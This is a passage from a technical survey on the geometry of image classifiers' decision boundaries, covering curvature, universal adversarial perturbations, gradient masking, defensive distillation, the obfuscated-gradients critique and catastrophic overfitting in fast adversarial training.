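If the boundary is flat, only the component of its normal that lies in the subspace helps the attack. The projection of a unit normal onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace has length about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the shortest perturbation within the subspace has length about $D\sqrt{d/m}$. For a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, this is about $10D$. The estimate is fairly precise when $m$ is at least about 250, but it can be far too low for a single random line, which may run almost parallel to the boundary.

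A curved boundary can spoil this calculation because the perturbation travels a long way sideways. Over a sideways distance $t$, a boundary of curvature $\kappa$ departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa t^2/2$. With $t$ close to $D\sqrt{d/m}$, the departure is $\kappa D^2 d/(2m)$, which is small compared with $D$ only if $\kappa D$ is small compared with $m/d$. The theorem has a condition of exactly this form:

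$$\kappa D \leq \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\,\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that depends on $m$ and on the accepted probability of failure. If the condition holds, the flat formula stays correct up to constant factors with high probability.

Fawzi and colleagues define the theorem's $\kappa$ over the whole boundary between two classes, not as a principal curvature at one point. For each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it anywhere. The smallest of all these balls has radius $1/\kappa$. This definition treats bending in either direction the same and covers every point of the boundary. It excludes the creases where the boundaries of several classes meet, because each pair of classes has its own boundary.

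The condition is very strict. For $m = d/100$, the smallest ball must have a radius of more than $500D$. For a single random direction in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the radius must be more than 800 million times $D$, using the published constants and a failure parameter of 0.05. Nobody can check this for a real network, so the researchers tested the formula's prediction instead. For 1,000 images per network, they used a method similar to DeepFool to estimate the shortest perturbation in the full space and in a random subspace. The table gives the measured ratio of the two lengths divided by the predicted ratio, with its standard deviation.

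| Network | $m = d/4$ | $m = d/16$ | $m = d/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The predictions are accurate to within 10%. A follow-up paper, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018), reports similar success for other kinds of noise. Because the table shows ratios, its values would not change if an attack overestimated both lengths by the same factor.

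Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the boundaries have little curvature. They also drew two-dimensional cross-sections through the shortest perturbation and a random direction, and these looked flat except at the creases. But both tests would miss a few strongly curved directions, so they show only that the boundary is flat in typical directions. Suppose that one of the 3,071 tangent directions at a CIFAR-10 image has the largest positive curvature allowed, $1/D$, and the rest are flat. A perturbation that moves $10D$ sideways in a random direction moves only about $0.18D$ along the curved one, so the boundary departs from its tangent plane by less than $0.02D$. The theorem's prediction is then almost exact, even though its condition fails badly.

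An attacker can find small adversarial perturbations even in a mostly random subspace. In one demonstration, researchers allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, which gave a subspace with about one dimension for every 228 input dimensions. They still found an invisible perturbation that changed the label to "pineapple".

### Connected regions and a few curved directions

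In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for the directions, missed by random tests, in which the boundary is curved. They also asked whether the inputs with a given label form one connected region or many separate pieces.

To test this, they used an attack to build paths between inputs with the same label. Their algorithm first checks the straight line between the two inputs. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm finds the smallest change that gives the line's midpoint the right label, then repeats the process between the changed midpoint and each end. The researchers ran this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings. One end was always an ordinary test image. The other was a second test image, an image of another class that an attack had moved into the region, or random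 noise moved there in the same way.

The algorithm found a path for every pair. So an adversarial "puma" made from a picture of something else is connected to real pumas by inputs that the network also labels "puma". This is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, though the algorithm checked each path only at sampled points and could have missed a narrow gap. The regions aren't convex. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't.

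The researchers computed all the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point that DeepFool found, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, LeNet and Network in Network. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones dominated.

Some of the strongly curved directions were the same for different images. The researchers collected the most curved directions at 100 training images, extracted the shared ones and tested them at 1,000 new images, where the boundary was much more curved along them than along random directions. The first few shared directions looked like small patches of stripes, similar to the edge detectors that image networks often learn.

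The networks were also most sensitive in these directions. The next table shows how much of a vector's length lies in the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions.

| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

A random vector should have $\sqrt{200/3072} = 0.255$ of its length in the subspace, and the measured value matches. For LeNet, the subspace contains 6.5% of the dimensions but about 41% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation. Noise inside the subspace also changed far more labels than noise of the same size outside it. Differences between real images lie mostly outside the subspace, which is consistent with the finding that straight lines between images of the same class tend to stay in that class's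 region.

The researchers used the excess of negative curvature to detect adversarial images. When an attack pushes an image just across the boundary, the surface that bent away from the original image bends around the altered one, so the sign of the mean curvature flips. With the best threshold, a test based on this curvature was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. It also correctly guessed the original label for 92% of the altered images on GoogLeNet and 74% on VGG-19. The test worked less well with perturbations two or five times longer, because the altered images were no longer right beside that piece of boundary.

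### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes a network's answer when added to most images. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is computed for one image and generally fails on others. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two geometric explanations for why universal perturbations exist. For simplicity, its theorems assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary.

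The first explanation requires only flat boundaries with correlated normals. Suppose the normals at different images all lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. A random vector in this subspace has about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its length along any given normal, so a length on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ is enough to cross many of the boundaries. Random noise needs a length on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. A linear classifier with ten classes always has such a subspace, because its normals are differences between ten weight vectors and so span at most nine dimensions.

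This explanation has two weaknesses. First, adding a vector $v$ moves some images towards their boundary and others away from it, so the theorem guarantees only that either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label of each image. A true universal perturbation uses the same sign for all images. Second, the normals of deep networks spread over more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the predicted length too large to explain the small universal perturbations found in practice.

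The second explanation uses directions in which the boundary bends around many images at once. Suppose the boundary comes $\kappa t^2$ closer to the level of the image after a sideways distance $t$. A purely sideways step then reaches the boundary when $\kappa t^2 = 1$, or at $t = 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. Because the boundary approaches on both sides, the step works equally well with either sign, so one vector can work on images whose normals point in opposite directions.

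If the boundary bends this way along most directions of an $m$-dimensional subspace, the second theorem guarantees a universal perturbation of length at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

that fails on only a small share of images, about $\delta$. The second term allows for random vectors that point slightly away from the boundary. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $m = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the length is 6.6. For comparison, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

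Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's Hessians at 100 training images and kept the subspace spanned by the directions with the largest positive curvature. When this subspace had few dimensions, the boundary also bent around new images in most of its directions. Random vectors from the subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of the new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. An earlier algorithm that builds universal perturbations by repeated attacks had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels.

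The earlier algorithm takes no account of curvature, but the perturbations it finds also lie along directions in which the boundary bends sharply around the images, which independently supports the explanation. Training a network on universal perturbations helps little because there is a whole subspace of them. Two random vectors from the subspace are almost perpendicular, so a network that learns to resist some perturbations remains vulnerable to others. The subspaces of LeNet and Network in Network overlap, which may be why universal perturbations often work on networks other than the one they were made for.

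### Fifty perpendicular perturbations

The 2016 and 2017 studies measured the boundary at its nearest point, in random subspaces and along shared directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the directions in which the boundary is closest to a given image. They used ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They tested 100 images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly.

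For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on for up to 50 perturbations. The solver kept every pixel within its limits throughout the search. Some earlier studies instead built perpendicular vectors first and then clipped the pixels, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped vectors was still perpendicular.

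This table, recalculated from their accuracy figures, gives the share of images for which the first and the tenth perturbation had at most the stated $\ell_2$ length.

| Length | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, first | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
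| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

After ordinary training, 89% of the images had ten perpendicular perturbations no longer than 0.25. The lengths kept growing up to the fiftieth perturbation, but at a slowing rate. The perturbations became visible at around the twentieth for the adversarially trained network and only after the fiftieth for the ordinarily trained one.

An affine classifier with ten classes has a boundary with at most nine faces around an image. The search takes the shortest way out first, and once it has used up the directions of all the normals, every remaining direction runs parallel to every face. Pixel limits aside, the search would therefore stop after at most nine perturbations. It found 50 for every image, so the network's boundary must bend, even though it's flat in most directions.

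The researchers stopped at 50, so that number doesn't measure the size of the vulnerable subspace. The count also depends on the search being greedy. If there is a single flat boundary at distance 0.1, one can choose 25 mutually perpendicular directions that each make the same angle with the normal, and a step of 0.5 along any of them reaches the boundary. The greedy search would find only the normal. A poor early choice can also lengthen every later perturbation, since the later ones must be perpendicular to it.

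To see what lies between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and searched each one for the boundary. The distance to the boundary increased smoothly with the dimension of the subspace. In most cross-sections, the boundary stayed fairly close to the data point between the chosen directions, but in a few it lay much further away. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, contrary to theories that they are isolated or caused by narrow spikes in the boundary.

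This conclusion is plausible, but the sampling was biased towards it. The researchers discarded directions in which the boundary was outside the permitted pixel range, which removed up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network. Distant boundary points are more likely to be out of range, so the remaining distances are probably too short on average. The problem was much worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already at their limits. In six-dimensional subspaces for the ordinary MNIST network, the boundary was out of range in about 90% of the sampled directions, and the search found fewer than 30 perturbations for more than 95% of the images.

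### Curvature and training

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature for 50 of the images and the first ten perturbations of each. They trained these networks with ELU, a smooth activation function. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the creases. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dealt with this in some of their work by comparing gradients at nearby points, which gives an average curvature over a chosen distance.

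Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The curvature was much more extreme within the subspaces of adversarial perturbations than within random subspaces, which supports the earlier finding that the boundary curves in only a few directions and that attacks use those directions. The boundary was also more curved between an image and its adversarial copy than between two test images.

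Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, but the difference was much clearer in adversarial subspaces than in random ones, so a study that used only random directions would have missed most of it. Part of the change may follow from the increase in distance. Positive curvature at the nearest boundary point can be as high as 10 when the boundary is 0.1 from the image, but no higher than 1.25 when it is 0.8 away. Comparing curvature multiplied by distance, the quantity in the 2016 theorem, would separate the two effects.

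The type of training mattered more than the architecture. The two ordinary networks had similar distances. The two adversarially trained networks were also similar, but less closely, with larger distances for the WideResNet. The curvature patterns also looked alike, but the researchers had the resources to test only ten images and eight directions on the WideResNet.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. On ResNet-50, the 50 perturbations were spread more evenly across the wrong classes for eight of the ten original classes. Paiton and colleagues suggest that, after this training, a class's neighbours depend less on how closely the classes resemble each other. The evidence is weak, because on the WideResNet the spread became more even for only six classes, and for cats the two architectures changed in opposite directions.

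The boundary also moves during ordinary training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) ran DeepFool after every epoch on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The average distance to the boundary jumped in the first epoch and then fell for the rest of training, equally for training and test images. Overfitting doesn't easily explain this, because the distance fell even while the test error was still improving. The distance fell much less with adversarial training. DeepFool's error could change as the boundary's curvature changes, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

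### Does the boundary bend round the image or away from it?

Universal perturbations seem to need a boundary that bends round the image. But Fawzi and colleagues in 2017 and Paiton and colleagues in 2026 both found that, after ordinary training, the mean curvature near images tends to be negative. The papers might use opposite sign conventions, so each is worth checking against the rule that only a boundary that bends round the image must have a radius of curvature at least as large as its distance from the image.

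Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward" towards the image, which could mean that it bends round the image or away from it. But they add that positive curvature at the nearest point requires a radius of curvature larger than the distance to the image, so they must mean that the boundary bends round it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that positive curvature shortens the perturbation needed in a given direction, which is true only if the boundary bends round the data point. The inequality in the formal condition of their curved model is reversed. For a flat boundary, the condition as written would imply that the unaltered image already has a different label. Their proof uses the opposite inequality, which agrees with their statement about curvature.

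Fawzi and colleagues write that the decision boundary has negative curvature near natural images. Their detection algorithm subtracts the logit of the image's own class from the rival class's logit, so negative curvature means the boundary bends away from the image. One of their tables shows the opposite signs, with positive mean curvature at 97% of natural images for LeNet and 94% for Network in Network. The table would describe the same shape if they had computed it with the logits subtracted in the other order.

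Positive curvature therefore has the same meaning in all three papers, and their results are compatible because a mean over thousands of directions barely constrains the curvature in any few of them. Suppose the boundary has a curvature of $+0.5$ in 50 directions and $-0.02$ in the other 3,021. The mean is about $-0.012$, but the 50 directions could still supply universal perturbations. The slight average bend away from the image may also have affected the random-subspace experiments, where the ImageNet perturbations at $m = d/100$ were 4% longer than a flat boundary predicts. However, an attack that works less well inside a subspace would have the same effect.

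It is harder to explain why Paiton and colleagues found mostly negative curvature even within the subspaces of each image's own adversarial perturbations. They chose directions in which the boundary is close to one image, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose directions in which it curves positively near many images, so the two subspaces may have little in common. The region around an image could resemble a square whose sides bow in towards the centre. The boundary would then be close to the image in several perpendicular directions, bend away from it at each near point and be further away at the corners. This shape would fit the occasional distant parts of the boundary in the cross-sections, but neither group measured its network's curvature along the other's directions.

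### Were the earlier curvature formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers computed boundary curvature incorrectly. A 2016 paper by Ben Poole and colleagues used the matrix

$$\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|_2}, \qquad P = I - n n^\top, \qquad n = \frac{\nabla F}{\|\nabla F\|_2},$$

where $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies along the normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis and the 2017 paper on classification regions print almost the same formula, but with $\nabla F$ in place of $n$. Paiton and colleagues instead describe the boundary locally as the graph of a function with one input fewer, and derive the shape operator from that.

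They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius. For a radius of 0.1, the correct value is 10. Their own method was exact apart from rounding. Poole's formula had an average error of 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five dimensions and 1 in ten dimensions.

These errors come from an extra eigenvalue. The matrix has $d$ eigenvalues, but the boundary has only $d-1$ principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue corresponds to the normal direction and is always zero. If the other $d-1$ values are all correct, the average error is $10/d$, which gives exactly 5, 2 and 1. Poole's formula is therefore correct without the extra zero. Keeping it changes the mean curvature for a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.03%.

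The version with the unnormalised gradient is a real mistake, because $P$ then removes the normal part only if the gradient has length 1. In the same test, its average error reached about 150,000. It's unclear whether the mistake was in the code or only in print, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier results may be correct. Their measurements agree with the main findings of 2017, a mostly flat boundary with negative mean curvature near natural images, so those findings no longer depend on the disputed formula.

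Paiton and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 architectures, both residual convolutional networks, and left non-smooth activations such as ReLU and a wider range of architectures to future work. The earlier curvature studies also used convolutional image classifiers, the largest being ImageNet networks such as GoogLeNet and VGG-19. None of these studies measured a transformer, so we can't tell from their results whether its boundary also curves in only a few directions.

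## Why can an attack fail when the boundary is close?

In the earlier example, the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2, and the lead shrinks by 4 per unit of $\ell_2$ length, so the boundary is 0.5 away. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the lead to 2,000, and softmax then gives the rival a probability of about $e^{-2000}$. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the rival's probability as 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1.

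The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus 1. For any other logit, the gradient is the probability of the class it belongs to. Here the correct class's probability is exactly 1 and the others are 0, so all of these gradients are zero. The input gradient is therefore zero too, and FGSM returns the image unchanged, whatever the budget. Taking more steps doesn't help, because each step starts from the same point. A random start helps only if it lands very close to the boundary, because the rival's probability stays at zero until the correct class's logit lead over it falls to about 104. At a slope of 4,000, that happens 0.026 from the boundary, so the loss is flat for the first 95% of the way.

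DeepFool divides the lead by the length of the lead's gradient, so it computes $2000/4000 = 0.5$, the same distance as before. But it has to work with logits. Carlini and Wagner report that it fails on a saturated network when it uses the probabilities instead.

The example is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which nearby adversarial perturbations still exist but gradients no longer point to them. Masking changes which perturbations an attack can find, but not necessarily the distance to the boundary.

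### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, multiplied the logits in much the same way, though its inventors didn't intend it to. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, and used that network to label the training images with probabilities instead of single classes. They then trained a second network of the same design on those labels, at the same temperature, and set $T$ back to 1 to classify new images.

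Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and some gradients shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$. They also reported that the average share of a digit's pixels an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. This estimate of the distance to the boundary came from the same attack, so anything that hindered the attack would also have increased the estimate.

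For fixed logits, a high temperature $T$ makes a network less sensitive to its input, because dividing the logits by $T$ shrinks the gradient. Papernot et al. used this to explain defensive distillation. They expected the benefit to remain at $T = 1$ because the weights stay the same, though they added that this needed more formal analysis. But the logits grow during training. To fit the same labels at $T = 100$, a network has to produce logits about 100 times larger, and these enter the softmax at full size when $T$ is set back to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

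Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in less than a year. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they divided the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the few-pixel attack. On the distilled network, the modified attack produced a chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts and changed about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network.

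Carlini and Wagner then used their distance-minimising attack, which works on logits, to test whether raising the temperature moved the boundary or only made the earlier attack fail. In the original experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had reduced the few-pixel attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Over the same range, Carlini and Wagner found practically no correlation ($-0.05$) between the temperature and the mean $\ell_2$ distance on MNIST.

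Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness, but their CIFAR-10 results make this claim slightly too strong. The average perturbation needed to reach a wrong class was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. Either the boundary moved a little or their attack was less accurate on the distilled network. They also couldn't explain why FGSM kept failing even after they divided the logits by $T$.

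Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made images that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin, and nearly all of these fooled the distilled network too. The margin had to be about twice as large as the one needed for images made on one ordinary network to fool another.

### Saturation without a defence

Ordinary training can saturate a network if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. For two similar-looking marks, one network's logit for the correct class led by 97.8 and 36.6. The smaller lead gives the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-16}$, which is enough for a usable gradient. The larger lead gives about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is too small for 32-bit numbers to hold at full precision,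 and the researchers' software returned a gradient of exactly zero.

They attacked the networks with APGD, a multi-step attack that adjusts its own step size, first using the usual loss and then the difference between the two logits. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy for two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on clear examples and the other on ambiguous marks as well.

| Training images | Loss in the attack | 4/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
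|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous | Usual | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear only | Usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear only | Logit difference | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attack turn any image into any other, so the 64.4% and 100% in the last column can't be true robust accuracies. When the attack uses the logit difference, it fools the first network on every image at the smallest budget, but fools the second on only 8% of images at a budget eight times as large. Both networks have masked gradients, but the boundary is very close to the images in one and apparently much further away in the other. Evidence of masking therefore invalidates a robustness estimate without showing what the right value is.

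In 2013, an attack by Biggio and colleagues stalled on undefended PDF detectors because the score was almost flat. This problem was closely related to gradient masking, though Mahmood and colleagues believe their later work was the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and how the defence works. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design.

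"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three kinds of gradient problem that can make an attack fail. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, or because of rounding errors, as in the ballot networks. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, where the gradient is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about $10^{-15}$, and fifty factors of 2 give about $10^{15}$.

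| Defence | What it does | Cause of masking | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Stochastic | 0% |
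| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws the image with a generative model | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Their attacks didn't contradict the claims made for the other two defences. One, a form of multi-step adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The other, a related method, kept 15% at half that budget.

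Thermometer encoding was designed to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial perturbations. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves these digits the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For image compression and similar steps, whose output closely resembles their input, they treated the derivative as 1.

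On CIFAR-10, a network with thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. The designers reported 80% accuracy when they added adversarial training, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% for multi-step adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only weak perturbations.

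Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation. A single gradient may mostly reflect the choices made in that run, but the average shows which changes to the image help the attack overall. For stochastic activation pruning, averaging ten gradients per step was enough. The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack on all the possible choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

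Defense-GAN is harder to judge. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that its generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would pass through unchanged. The real defence's search for a matching generated image is inexact, and this disrupts the perturbation. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images, which doesn't establish whether the other 55% are safe.

### Warning signs

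Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the defended network's gradients, do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
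- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

In each case, a search with more information or more freedom does no better than one with less, which shouldn't happen if the attack works properly. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone had broken it. Images made to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. The ballot networks show the third and fifth signs.

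Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case. Random sampling is a particularly weak test because noise in high dimensions rarely reaches even a nearby boundary.

### Training against a single step

A network can also learn to mask its gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST digits and FGSM-perturbed copies, recomputing the copies as the weights changed. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the direction of the perturbations mattered.

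But FGSM tests only one point per image. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the newly trained network on images made to fool the original network, and it got 19.6% of them wrong. That is slightly more than the 17.9% it got wrong when the images were made using its own gradients, so this is a weak case of the second warning sign. The gap is too small to prove masking, but it shows that FGSM wasn't finding the worst perturbations.

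Training on FGSM images rewards a network for being right where the step ends. One way to achieve this is to move the boundary further away. Another is to bend the loss so that the step ends somewhere harmless. Let $t$ be the fraction of an FGSM step completed, and suppose that the correct class's lead along the step is

$$m(t) = 1 - 5t + 5.5t^2 .$$

The lead starts at 1 and at first shrinks at a rate of 5, so the linear approximation predicts $-4$ at the end of the step, but the actual value is 1.5. The perturbed image is therefore an easy training example, even easier than the original. But the lead is negative between about 30% and 61% of the way along the step, so a perturbation less than a third as large changes the answer.

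### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues described a sudden form of this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on FGSM images becomes moderately robust, then loses all its robustness within one pass through the data. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this collapse at around epoch 23 of 30 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

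| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under multi-step PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have thought that the network's robustness had doubled. In fact, the network had overfitted to FGSM. It hadn't memorised its training images, since its accuracy under FGSM rose on test images too.

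Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y),\; \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x+\eta,y)\big)\right],$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If the loss is linear in this box, the alignment is 1. At 0.05, the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image says very little about the loss elsewhere in the box. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step had been nearly as damaging as the multi-step attack.

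This kind of masking is narrower than saturation because it only defeats attacks that extrapolate from a single gradient. The gradients aren't zero, and PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it still finds adversarial perturbations easily.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough for them to see what had changed, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. On a clean image, this filter's output was negative at most positions, so most of its ReLU units were off, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on.

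If 1% of equally weighted units are on at the image, 50% are on after noise is added, and half of the original 1% stay on, the cosine is $0.005/\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.07$. Setting the real filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, which is close to its value before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Preventing the collapse

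Wong and colleagues' remedy was to take a random step before the gradient step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded from two experiments that this helps by shortening the perturbations, not by varying them. They first trained with PGD but moved every pixel change to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They then tried FGSM with no randomness and reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255, which is roughly the average size of the perturbations that the random step produces. With early stopping, this gave 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random step and 36.4% with the full FGSM step. The random step raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

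Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is one minus the gradient alignment, multiplied by a chosen weight. It depends only on the gradients' directions, so shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce it. FGSM training with GradAlign didn't collapse at any budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, or in runs of 200 epochs. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

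GradAlign keeps FGSM accurate enough to train against. High alignment makes the training perturbations closer to the worst ones in the box, so the network has to learn to resist those. Alignment alone doesn't put the boundary far away, since a linear classifier has perfect alignment and can still be very fragile.

GradAlign may be more complicated than necessary. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that aligning the logits instead of the gradients works better and halves the training time, and that adding noise to the images can replace alignment altogether. The collapse also varies by dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM training with the random step failed after three epochs while plain FGSM training didn't, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10.

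*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training perturbations begin to lower the loss before the collapse, although the attack is supposed to raise it. The lead $m(t)$ above behaves this way, since it ends higher than it began. A penalty on these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

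*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. This loss may cause the collapse or only be another symptom of it.

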